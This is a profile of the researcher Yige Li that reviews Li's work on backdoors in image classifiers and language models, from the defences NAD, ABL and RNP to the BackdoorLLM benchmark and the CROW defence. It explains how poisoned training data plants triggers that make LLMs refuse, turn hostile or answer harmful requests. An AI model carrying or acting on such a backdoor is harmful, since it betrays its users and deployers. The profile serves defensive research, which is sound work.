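# Yige Li: from a PhD at Xidian University to backdoor research at Singapore Management University

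## Who is Yige Li, and what is backdoor research?

Yige Li is a machine-learning security researcher in computer scientist Jun Sun's research group at Singapore Management University (SMU). Li studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. Li's early papers, from a doctorate at Xidian University in China, deal with models that classify images. The more recent ones are mostly about large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt, and about models that handle images and text together. Li's homepage now also lists AI agents as a research interest.

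### How a backdoor works

Suppose a model is learning to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, ships and frogs. A few of its training pictures have a black-and-white checkerboard in the lower-right corner, and all of those are labelled "aeroplane". The model learns the ten classes correctly, but it also learns that a checkerboard means "aeroplane", because that rule is easy to learn and always right for those pictures. After training, it labels an ordinary picture of a frog as a frog, but labels the same picture with a checkerboard in the corner as an aeroplane.

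The checkerboard is the trigger, and the doctored pictures are poisoned data. In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) trace this pattern to BadNets, the attack that laid the foundation for backdoor research on deep neural networks. Later triggers are harder to spot, such as a single pixel, a faint reflection or noise too weak for a person to see. In an LLM, the trigger can be a word or the topic of the conversation.

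Nothing has to go wrong in the training itself for this to happen. Training lowers a model's average error over all its examples, and Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, write that error as a sum of two parts:

training error = error on the clean examples + error on the poisoned examples

Ordinary training lowers the loss on both clean and poisoned examples, because nothing marks the poisoned ones as unwanted. The model learns both the task its owner wanted and the one the attacker added. Li has framed the problem this way ever since, including in the work on LLMs.

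### How researchers measure one

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that someone has poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) attacked image classifiers in six different ways. Before any defence, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 99.04% and the average clean accuracy was 83.50%. Someone who tested these models only on ordinary pictures would find them right about five times in six and see no sign of the backdoor.

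A defence has to lower the ASR while keeping clean accuracy high. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a model that guesses at random among ten classes has an ASR of only about 10%, but it is useless.

Backdoor attacks can succeed at very low poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues plotted in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* came close to 100% ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 250 of 50,000 pictures. Two powerful attacks still succeeded with 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. *Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale image collection would cost 60 US dollars. That share is much smaller than the 0.2% to 10% that Li's team tested, so the estimate is better evidence that outsiders can tamper with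 such data than that a given attack would work at that price.

An LLM may produce what an attacker wants even without a backdoor, so its ASR needs a baseline. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore report the ASR both with and without the trigger in their benchmark, *BackdoorLLM*. In one task, the attack aims to make a model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. An unmodified copy of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 21.05% of these requests without the trigger and 26.32% with it. An ASR of 30% would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor on that task, but strong evidence on a task with a baseline near zero.

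### Two positions a defender can be in

*Neural Attention Distillation* is about defenders who receive a finished model that somebody else has trained. The model contains a backdoor, and the defender has a small set of trustworthy examples, equal to 5% of the training data in the main experiments. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) assume about 1%, or 500 pictures for CIFAR-10, and set the more ambitious goal of also finding out as much as possible about the attack, such as what the trigger looks like and which class it leads to. The defender cannot access the poisoned pictures and so has to work on the model itself. The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data, here the trustworthy examples.

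Other defenders run the training themselves but cannot be sure the data are clean, as in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. The defender has all the training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, how many are, or whether any are. Discarding everything suspicious wastes useful examples if the data are clean. Waiting is also risky, because the model may have learned the backdoor from a poisoned example by the time that example stands out. The paper's method therefore includes unlearning, which is training that raises the model's error on chosen examples so that it loses what it learned from them.

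A good result in one position may not help in the other. The recipient of a finished model has some clean data but never sees the poisoned data, and the supplier may also have tampered with the training procedure or changed the model's internal values directly. The trainer can rule out such tampering but has no guaranteed clean data to start from.

The recipient's position is probably more common for LLMs, since few organisations train such models from scratch. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues describe an attacker who privately trains a backdoored model and publishes it on an open platform such as Hugging Face. Other people then unknowingly build it into their applications.

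### From Xidian to Singapore

Li completed a PhD at Xidian under Xixiang Lyu. Li's homepage gives no dates for the degree or the current job, so the chronology here comes from the affiliations on papers. These are decent evidence, but they can lag behind a move by some months.

Both 2021 papers list Li's affiliation as Xidian, and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* gives a Xidian student account as the contact address. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning*, from 2023, still lists Xidian.

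Two papers from January 2024 give different affiliations for Li. The paper by Jiang and colleagues, dated 6 January, lists Li at Xidian with the student address. The first version of *Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, dated 27 January, lists Li at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Bosch Research Asia Pacific, and notes that Li did part of the work as an intern at Bosch. The earlier paper may have kept an old address, or the internship may have overlapped with the end of the doctorate. Li's homepage mentions neither the internship nor a post at Fudan, so it is unclear what the Fudan affiliation involved.

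Li had finished the PhD by May 2024. The earliest dated evidence of Li in Singapore is an SMU email address in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper of 28 May that Sun co-wrote, so Li had joined SMU by then. *BackdoorLLM* followed on 23 August and listed SMU as Li's affiliation from the first version on. Li's exact start date does not appear to be public, and neither does a thesis record or the date of the degree.

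Li's current job title is also somewhat uncertain. In April 2026, the heading of Li's homepage read "Research Scientist", but the biography below it described Li as a "research fellow" supervised by Sun. Li may have been promoted without updating the biography, but no SMU staff page seems to be available to confirm the current title.

### Lyu, Ma and Sun

Three senior researchers appear repeatedly among Li's co-authors. Lyu, Li's doctoral supervisor, co-authored all three main papers from the Xidian years. Lingjuan Lyu, who also co-authored those papers, is a different person, who worked at Ant Group and later Sony AI. Xingjun Ma was at Deakin University in Australia when the 2021 papers came out, and had moved to Fudan and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory by 2023. Ma and Li's supervisor are both corresponding authors on all three papers, so Ma was closely involved in the doctoral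 work from the start, though at a different university.

Sun, Li's supervisor at SMU, comes from another tradition. In *Research Statement*, Sun (2025) describes a programme that applies formal methods (mathematically rigorous ways of specifying and checking how a system behaves) to AI safety and security. The group wants to evaluate AI models, make them safer, and eventually certify them. Li co-authored five of the 31 publications Sun selects there, all on evaluating or repairing models and none on certifying them. Li's own method is experimental, and in *Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attacks* Li and colleagues call their work "purely empirical".

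ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, lists fourteen by Li, from 2021 to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Ma co-authored nine of them, Lyu four and Sun four. Ma and Lyu appear together on the three papers from Li's doctorate. Ma and Sun appear together only on *BackdoorLLM*, and no paper in the index includes both Lyu and Sun. Ma is thus the link between Li's work in China and in Singapore. Li and Lyu also published together after the move, on backdoors in language models in 2025.

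The multi-trigger paper's author list changed in a similar way. It first included Ma but not Sun, who had joined by the time the paper appeared in a journal in 2025 under the new title *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*.

### Publications and reviewing

The first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done most of the work. The corresponding author answers for the paper to readers and editors, and is often one of the senior people on the project. Li is first author of nine of the thirteen papers on Li's homepage, which lists Li as corresponding author of the other four. Four of the nine first-author papers were still preprints in April 2026.

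The table lists eight of the main papers, including *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which is about beneficial uses of backdoors. The conferences in the table are ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which are the field's three leading general conferences.

| Year | Paper | Subject | Venue | Li's place among the authors |
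|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First author** | | | | |
| 2021 | *Neural Attention Distillation* | Repairing a finished image model | ICLR | 1st of 6 |
| 2021 | *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | Training on suspect data | NeurIPS | 1st of 6 |
| 2023 | *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning* | Repairing a finished image model | ICML | 1st of 7 |
| 2025 | *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* | Several triggers in one dataset | *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* | 1st of 6 |
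| 2025 | *BackdoorLLM* | Benchmark of backdoors in LLMs | NeurIPS | 1st of 5 |
| 2026 | *Backdoor4Good* | Beneficial uses of backdoors in LLMs | Preprint | 1st of 9 |
| **Corresponding author** | | | | |
| 2025 | *CROW* | Removing backdoors from LLMs | ICML | 3rd of 4 |
| 2026 | *Propaganda AI* | Semantic divergence (differences of meaning) in LLM answers | ICLR | 3rd of 4 |

Nay Myat Min is the first author on both *CROW* and *Propaganda AI*, and Sun is the last author. During the doctorate, Li was the first author, and Lyu and Ma were the corresponding authors. Li is now a corresponding author on these later papers, which suggests a more senior role in the projects.

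Li also reviews for most of the large conferences in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and for four IEEE journals. The homepage lists a top-reviewer distinction from NeurIPS 2025 and an invitation to be an area chair for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). An area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. ACL focuses on language processing, so the invitation fits Li's shift from images to LLMs.

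Automatic author profiles can misrepresent Li's record because several researchers publish under the name Yige Li. In July 2025 the page for that name on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, mixed the backdoor papers with work on commuting around Shanghai, logistics data, recognising emotions from brain signals, and the geology of the Tibetan Plateau. None of the six journal articles on it is listed on Li's homepage or shares a co-author with the backdoor papers. The entry most easily mistaken for Li's is a 2006 paper on model checking, a formal method close to Sun's field, but it was published fifteen years before Li's first backdoor paper. A publication count or career start date taken from that page would be wrong. The fourteen entries in ML Anthology do not have this problem, as they all concern the security or reliability of AI models, but that list leaves out journal articles and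 some conference papers, including the one by Zhao and colleagues.

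## What did the doctoral papers at Xidian show, and how have they held up?

Li's three main doctoral papers each propose a backdoor defence for image classifiers. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD, 2021) and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP, 2023) repair a trained model, while Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL, 2021) protects the training itself. In its own paper, each defence cut the average attack success rate (ASR) on its main test to below 8% for the attacks that Li's team tried. In later tests, each defence did much worse under some conditions.

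### Neural Attention Distillation

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean pictures weakens the backdoor but often leaves much of it in place. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning alone left an average attack success rate of 37.36%. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses the fine-tuned model to guide a second round of training.

The defender first copies the backdoored model and fine-tunes the copy on the clean pictures. This copy, the "teacher", does not change after that. The defender then trains the original backdoored model, the "student", on the same pictures to classify them correctly and to have its strongest internal responses in the same parts of each picture as the teacher.

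Each layer of an image network produces many grids of numbers, called channels, and each channel shows how strongly the layer responds to some feature at each location. NAD squares these numbers and adds them up across channels to get one grid per layer, called an attention map, which shows where the layer responds most strongly. When a backdoored model receives a picture containing the trigger, the map has its highest values at the trigger.

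The student trains on this total:

total loss = classification loss + β × sum of the map distances

map distance = ‖ A(T)/‖A(T)‖ − A(S)/‖A(S)‖ ‖

Loss is the measure of error that training lowers. A(T) and A(S) are the teacher's and student's attention maps at the same depth, ‖ ‖ is the length of a map treated as a vector, and β sets how much the difference between the maps adds to the loss. The sum covers three depths in the network. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength. For example, if the maps have only two locations, a teacher map of (3, 4) and a student map of (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero. A student map of (0, 5) becomes (0, 1), which is about 0.63 from the teacher's (0.6, 0.8), so training pushes the student to respond more to the first location.

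A teacher with traces of the backdoor can still clean the student. Li and colleagues suggest that because the map adds up all channels, it also passes corrections to backdoor neurons that clean pictures do not activate. This can't be the full explanation, since squaring gives no correction to a channel whose output is exactly zero, but the explanation could hold for channels that respond weakly.

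With 5% of the training data as clean examples, NAD lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.66 points. The best of the three rival methods left an ASR of 25.59%. NAD did worst against the Trojan attack, which uses an optimised trigger and still had an ASR of 19.63%. With only 1% of the training data as clean examples, NAD's average ASR was still 35.93%.

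The team also chose β separately for each attack, which a real defender could not do without knowing the attack. As a workable alternative, they suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops to the lowest acceptable level. The 7.22% figure comes from the attack-specific values, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

ABL relies on two observations: models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and the poisoned examples usually all lead to the same class.

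Li and colleagues measured the speed by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. For six of the nine, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data), while the loss on clean pictures fell more slowly. They argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger has to be easy to learn if a small number of poisoned pictures is to plant it.

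ABL first widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean pictures, then uses the poisoned pictures it finds to undo the backdoor. It does this because deleting the pictures with the lowest loss does not work. Some poisoned pictures keep a high loss, and a strong attack needs only a few of them to remain. Later in training, many clean pictures have a low loss too.

For the first 20 of 100 epochs, ABL replaces each example's ordinary loss, ℓ, with

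sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

where γ is a threshold of 0.5, and the sign is +1 above the threshold and −1 below it. An example with a loss of 1.3 counts as +1.3, and training lowers its loss as usual. An example with a loss of 0.2 counts as −0.2. Because training tries to make the total as small as possible, it now pushes that example's loss back up towards 0.5. Most clean examples end up hovering around the threshold. The loss on poisoned examples drops so quickly that many of them fall well below it anyway.

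After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains on a different total:

average loss on the remaining examples − average loss on the isolated examples

The minus sign is the unlearning step, since making this total smaller means raising the loss on the isolated examples.

Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 training pictures are poisoned, and that the 500 pictures ABL isolates for having the lowest loss are all poisoned. The other 4,500 poisoned pictures are still among the 49,500 that the model keeps learning from. The formula averages each group separately, and the 4,500 make up only one eleventh of their group, so the 500 isolated pictures together carry eleven times as much weight as the 4,500. All 5,000 also teach the same link between the trigger and one class, so breaking it for the 500 mostly breaks it for the rest.

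On CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average attack success rate over ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%. Average clean accuracy was 84.76%, about a point higher than without a defence. Ordinary training on clean data gave 89.12%, so the abstract overstates the result by equating it with training on purely clean data. When the team ran ABL on a dataset with no poison, accuracy was 88.41%, less than a point below ordinary training.

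ABL was weaker against Blend, an attack that faintly overlays a second image on the whole picture. ABL left an attack success rate of 16.23%, compared with 4.56% for NAD. Li and colleagues suspect that such a trigger is harder to isolate because it looks too much like the natural backgrounds of clean pictures.

The team also raised the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data. At a rate of 50%, the ASR for four attacks ranged from 4.98% to 27.28%. At 70%, ABL still stopped BadNets, with an ASR of 5.02%, but it failed against the other three attacks, with ASRs of 29.29% for Trojan, 62.28% for Blend and 69.36% for Dynamic, whose trigger varies from picture to picture. The team argues that nobody should train on such data. That is reasonable, but a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate cannot tell whether it is too high for ABL to work.

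### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

ABL unlearns poisoned pictures. RNP has to work without any, so it unlearns clean ones and looks at what is left. It has three steps:

1. **Unlearn.** Training raises the model's loss on 500 clean pictures until its accuracy is about 10%, no better than guessing. This step can change every neuron separately. The pictures contain no trigger, so the backdoor mostly survives. The damaged model tends to put every picture in the attacker's chosen class, which reveals that class to the defender.
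2. **Recover.** Training now lowers the loss on the same 500 pictures, but it can adjust only one number for each filter, a group of weights that looks for one pattern across the picture. The number starts at 1, which leaves the filter as it is, and can fall as far as 0, which switches the filter off.
3. **Prune.** The defender goes back to the original model and removes the filters whose numbers fell close to 0.

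Recovery needs coarser control than unlearning, because if it could also change each neuron separately, it would simply reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues say that the coarser control forces the network to reuse backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, which exposes those neurons. The formula also allows a simpler explanation. Recovery can only turn filters down, and the damaged model puts nearly everything in the attacker's class, so the easiest way to classify clean pictures correctly again is to turn down the filters that favour that class.

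The experiments support the design, whichever explanation is right. The team tried all four combinations of neuron-level and filter-level steps against BadNets, and only the combination of unlearning by neuron and recovering by filter removed the backdoor features throughout the network. Recovery without unlearning did not lower the attack success rate, and unlearning without recovery ruined accuracy on clean data.

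Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96.34% to 5.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. Removing 41 neurons from the BadNets model lowered its ASR from 100% to 0.20%.

The paper lists three limits. RNP has no theoretical guarantee against new attacks, it reduces accuracy too much on lightweight networks such as EfficientNet, and it works poorly when the poisoning rate is 1% or less. The last limit matters most because attacks can succeed at even lower rates. When RNP used 10% of the training set as clean data instead of 1%, clean accuracy under the Dynamic and CL attacks fell from nearly 90% to below 30%, perhaps because longer unlearning led RNP to prune clean neurons as well.

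Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, made the unlearning step a general first stage. The defender unlearns the clean behaviour, then applies existing detection or removal methods to the exposed model. They tested this against ten image attacks and six attacks on text classifiers. According to the paper, Li did the work during an internship at Fudan, which helps explain the Fudan affiliation on Li's papers from that year.

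### Why NAD's score kept changing

Both later papers used NAD as a comparison, and its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was higher each time. Five attacks (BadNets, Trojan, Blend, CL and SIG) appear in all three papers, so the last column of the table averages only those five.

| Paper | Attacks | Network | Clean data | Average ASR after NAD | Five shared attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Attention Distillation* | 6 | WideResNet-16-1 | 5% | 7.22% | 8.0% |
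| *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | 10 | WideResNet-16-1 | 5% | 20.40% | 8.9% |
| *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning* | 12 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 13.65% | 6.3% |

The original average also includes one attack that the team ran on traffic signs instead of CIFAR-10.

Against the attacks tested in both, NAD did about as well in the later papers as in its own. Its average ASR was higher in the later papers because they added harder attacks, especially ones that manipulate the network's internal features. One of these, feature collision, still had an ASR of 58.68% after NAD in the ABL paper.

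NAD did better on the shared attacks in the RNP paper than in the original NAD paper, although it had only a fifth as much clean data. In the original paper, a cut of that size had raised the average ASR to 35.93%. The RNP paper used ResNet-18, a larger network than the original's WideResNet-16-1, and the team retuned NAD for each attack. Either change could explain the improvement. A single ASR for a defence therefore means little without details of the attacks, the network and the amount of clean data.

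### Ten triggers in one dataset

Earlier tests of all three defences used one attack at a time, usually aimed at one class. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without those limits. They describe most defences as searching for a "shortcut", an easy route from a trigger to a particular class. If an attacker creates shortcuts to every class, no single one stands out.

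They put ten different triggers into the same training set, each in 1% of the pictures, and tested three ways of relabelling the poisoned pictures, with one shared class, the class after the correct one, or a random class. The attack success rates, averaged over four networks, were 98.50%, 88.04% and 86.40% respectively, so the triggers could largely coexist. When a total poisoning rate of 0.2% was spread over the ten triggers, the averages fell to 33.25%, 2.97% and 23.28%.

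Triggers interfered with each other more when they were added one after another. The attack success rate of a single-pixel trigger fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the team trained in a second trigger, and to 2.48% after a third. Some triggers also activated each other's backdoors, probably because their patterns are similar.

The team then gave several defences 500 clean pictures and a ResNet-18 with all ten triggers. NAD left an average ASR of 30.79% when the triggers shared a target class, 53.54% when they shifted the prediction to the next class and 62.88% when the target class was random. In the shared-class case, it lowered clean accuracy by 8.48 points. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, another defence, left a lower ASR than NAD in the shared-class case, at 9.74%, but a higher one in the other two cases.

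The paper tested RNP's unlearning step only as a way to detect backdoored models. The step was the best of four detectors, but all four did much worse when the triggers led to many classes, and none could identify those classes.

These results undermine the assumption that a backdoor leads to one class. ABL's unlearning uses this assumption, and RNP needs it to reveal the attacker's target. The results are weaker evidence against ABL's other observation, that models learn poisoned examples faster, because the experiments did not compare learning speeds. Unlearning followed by a removal method may still work. Li and colleagues report that it brought the ASR to 3% or less in preliminary tests, with clean accuracy above 90%, but they give only that summary, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

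### Tests by other researchers

Li's defences are still common points of comparison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found ABL among the five most frequent baselines. They also tested 16 defences, including NAD. On CIFAR-100, NAD gave the best overall balance, but its ASR was still about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, it severely damaged clean accuracy. Most other defences failed there too, so this is a wider problem with methods developed on small pictures.

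Yang, Xu and colleagues compared NAD and RNP with their new defence on nine attacks in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. The average ASR was 23.15% after NAD and 13.56% after RNP. Most of RNP's average comes from one attack, DFST, which hides its trigger in the style of the picture. DFST's ASR after RNP was 99.86%, compared with 4.61% in the RNP paper. RNP's average over the other eight attacks was 2.8%.

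NAD and two other defences also failed almost completely against DFST, so Yang and colleagues may have used a stronger version of the attack. They may also have given the defences less clean data, since they describe it as 1% of the test set, which would be 100 pictures instead of RNP's usual 500. They had an interest in showing that older methods fall short. But they borrowed the idea of unlearning clean pictures to find the attacker's class for their own defence, and they report that it found the right class every time.

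ABL's most serious problem appears when there is almost no poison to remove. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, used BackdoorBench, a public toolkit that runs many attacks and defences under common settings, to test defences on models that had no working backdoor and at most ten poisoned pictures in their training data. ABL destroyed 41 of 50 such models, whereas Li's team had reported a drop of less than a point on clean data. ABL always isolates a fixed share of the examples, so with almost no poison it must unlearn ordinary pictures, and its formula sets no limit on how far their loss can rise. The different outcomes may depend on the network and training settings, but a defender who only suspects poisoning should not assume that ABL is harmless.

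The same audit shows how much NAD's results depend on the test settings. Against BadNets, NAD left an attack success rate of 1.4% in BackdoorBench but 48% in Xu and colleagues' own set-up, which used a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate.

Even a low ASR may not mean that the backdoor is gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports tests on four CIFAR-10 models treated with NAD. The original triggers worked only about 8% to 10% of the time, but alternative triggers worked 63% to 85% of the time. Some of those successes may not come from the old backdoor, because patterns designed to fool a model can sometimes mislead a clean one too. Still, the usual ASR, including every score in Li's three papers, covers only the trigger that the attacker originally planted.

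## What has Li's work in Singapore found about backdoors in language models?

An image classifier picks from a short, fixed list of classes, so a defender who suspects a backdoor knows every answer the attacker could want. RNP relies on this when it reveals the attacker's class. An LLM has no such list. An attacker may want one fixed sentence, a harmful answer to any harmful request, or a hostile tone whenever a certain company comes up, and countless texts would satisfy the last two goals. Triggers are also harder to identify, because a trigger can be a topic with no fixed wording instead of a strange word that a defender can search for.

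### What BackdoorLLM measured

Li's first large project at SMU was a common set of tests for backdoors in language models. *BackdoorLLM* covers over 200 experiments with eight attacks, seven defences and six model architectures, though three of the six are different sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The attacks belong to four families: poisoning the training data, editing the model's weights directly, steering its internal activity while it answers, and corrupting the worked reasoning in its prompt. The last two act on a finished model while it is in use, so they fit the usual meaning of "backdoor" only loosely.

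The table shows some results for BadNets with a made-up word as the trigger. The attacker wants the model to refuse harmless requests in targeted refusal, give hostile answers in sentiment steering, and answer harmful requests in jailbreaking.

| Model | Task | Unmodified model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Targeted refusal | 0.30% | 2.50% | 94.50% |
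| Llama-2-7B | Sentiment steering | 0.00% | 3.39% | 65.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreaking | 21.05% | 35.40% | 87.88% |
| Llama-2-13B | Jailbreaking | 10.53% | 9.09% | 90.91% |
| Mistral-7B | Jailbreaking | 84.47% | 57.92% | 89.80% |

In the last two rows, the attack looks equally serious on both models when the trigger is present, but their baselines are very different. The trigger raised the rate by 82 points on Llama-2-13B, while the original Mistral-7B already answered most harmful requests. Without the trigger, the backdoored Mistral was safer than the original. The training mix probably explains this. For Llama-2-7B, the team used 400 harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 400 without it, paired with refusals. If Mistral got the same mix, it learned to refuse more often as well as to respond to the trigger.

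Half of that fine-tuning set was poisoned, far more than in most of Li's tests on images. Usually only an attacker who controls the training can poison that much of the data. The attack also worked with fewer poisoned examples. BadNets had an ASR of 82.71% with 100 and 87.88% with 400.

How well a trigger worked depended heavily on the task. On Llama-2-7B, a trigger that names the current year had an ASR of only 5.08% for sentiment steering, but 54.91% for targeted refusal and 82.83% for jailbreaking. Li and colleagues suspect the sentiment steering result was low because numbers are too indistinct for a large model to link to a behaviour, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the same trigger worked much better on the other two tasks.

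The individual rows in the paper's results table are safer to use than the printed averages. The paper gives an average attack success rate of 92.09% for targeted refusal on Llama-2-7B, but the rates for the five attacks average 84.09%, which is also the figure in its later table of defences.

The benchmark won a first prize in SafeBench, a competition for new ways to measure AI risks. The contest drew nearly one hundred submissions and awarded three first prizes of $50,000 each, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter issue from the organiser, the Center for AI Safety. The other two went to Cybench, which tests hacking skills, and AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can withstand malicious instructions hidden in data. The contest appears as "SafetyBench" on Li's homepage and in the NeurIPS record. The newsletter uses an earlier title for the paper,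 without the words "and Defenses", so the judges may have seen a version with few or no defence tests.

### Does size protect a model?

One of the paper's main findings is that larger models resist weight poisoning better. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a single attack, BadEdit, and the largest model tested has eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

On a film-review task with no worked examples in the prompt, BadEdit's attack success rate was 99.54% on GPT-2, 88.57% on Llama-2-7B and 60.69% on Llama-3-8B. These models differ in design, age and training as well as size. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, but their results differ by 28 points, and Llama-3-8B was the more vulnerable of the two when the prompt included worked examples. BadEdit was developed on GPT-2, and Li and colleagues kept its original settings, including which layers to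 edit. The newer models may have needed different ones.

The paper reports the opposite for attacks on reasoning, with stronger models more vulnerable. Here the team could compare different sizes within one family. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 8.6% of Llama-2-7B's answers matched the attacker's wrong answer, compared with 15.8% for Llama-2-13B and 38.7% for Llama-2-70B. The share was 84.4% for Llama-3-70B.

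However, the attacker's answer in this test was the correct answer multiplied by a fixed number, so a model that cannot solve the problem cannot produce it, even if the attack has otherwise worked. The attacker's extra reasoning step already appeared in 82.5% of the smallest model's answers, compared with 99.2% for Llama-3-70B. Much of the apparent growth in vulnerability therefore comes from larger models being better at arithmetic. This still matters in practice, because a wrong answer the attacker chose is more useful to them than a random one.

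### Which defences worked

Li and colleagues also conclude that existing defences are largely ineffective. They tested the defences only against data poisoning, and their main results are for one model, Llama-2-7B. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over five attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Targeted refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on 100 clean examples | 37.99% | 83.82% |
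| Quantisation | Stores the model's weights less precisely | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning | Removes less important weights | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Decoding search | Changes how randomly the model picks words | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious words with a second model's choices | 0.09% | 42.22% |
| CROW | Trains for consistency between layers | 4.66% | 85.62% |

For jailbreaking, the conclusion holds for every defence except CleanGen. The paper's own table makes the defences look better than this because its "no defence" column for jailbreaking averages 96.14%. The figures in that column are identical to those for sentiment misclassification and appear to be a copying error. The 84.24% above comes from the paper's main table of attacks. It also fits the paper's statement that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised the ASR, which is true only against the lower baseline.

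CleanGen's 42.22% is better than it looks, because a defence that only removes the backdoor should not be expected to go much below the unmodified model's 26.32%.

For targeted refusal, "largely ineffective" is too strong. CROW removed most of the backdoor, and several simpler methods more than halved the ASR. Two of the good results need caution, though. The decoding search selected a very high level of randomness for this task, which can make an LLM's text incoherent, so a low ASR there may not mean the model is usable. CleanGen's 0.09% is hard to believe as a percentage, because the team used 200 test instructions and a single success would be 0.5%. The entries may be fractions, in which case the real average is about 9%.

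A seventh defence used GPT-4 to detect inputs containing a trigger. It did poorly on targeted refusal, which is unsurprising because the requests in that task are harmless apart from the trigger.

Li and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap between the tasks. The first is that a refusal backdoor always produces nearly the same sentence, which gives a defence a stable target, whereas a jailbreaking backdoor produces different text each time. The second is that further training can weaken a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, which helps the attacker. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper has no experiment that separates them.

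### How CROW works

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) comes from Li's own group, with Li as corresponding author. An LLM first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Dozens of layers then revise that list in turn, and the list after each layer is called a hidden state. *CROW* starts from the observation that each layer of a clean model changes the direction of the hidden state only slightly, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers.

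CROW measures these changes with a consistency loss:

consistency loss = average over tokens and layers of [1 − cos(H(l), H(l−1))]

H(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. The loss is 0 when the two states point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) followed by (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 and adds 0.2 to the loss.

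The defender has no triggered inputs to practise on, so CROW creates a substitute from clean ones:

disturbed input = H(0) + ε × sign(G)

H(0) is the original embedding, and G, the gradient, shows which way to move each number in it to raise the consistency loss. Every number moves by the same small amount, ε, which the team set to 0.1. The result is an input that unsettles the layers somewhat as a trigger would, although nobody knows the trigger. The model then trains on this total:

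total loss = language-modelling loss + α × consistency loss on the disturbed input

The first part keeps the model good at predicting text. The second trains it to remain stable when its input is disturbed, and α sets the balance between the two.

The mathematical argument is about amplification. If each of 32 layers enlarges a small disturbance by 10%, it ends up about 21 times as large. If each layer leaves its size unchanged, the disturbance stays small and the trigger no longer controls the output. This argument motivates the method but does not prove that it works, because small changes between layers on the training examples do not guarantee that a layer won't amplify other disturbances.

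Min and colleagues needed only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor for each model. On Llama-2-7B, the average ASR over five attacks fell from 33.15% to 0.52% for sentiment steering and from 84.09% to 4.72% for targeted refusal. The paper repeats the wrong figure of 92.09% in place of 84.09%. On CodeLlama-7B, CROW also lowered the ASR of a backdoor that inserts unwanted code, from 63.41% to 0.87%.

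CROW leaves the attack success rate above 5% in four of the 30 results for sentiment steering and targeted refusal, so the claim that it consistently brings the rate below 5% is slightly too strong. The highest rate is 25.00%, for a three-part trigger on Llama-2-13B.

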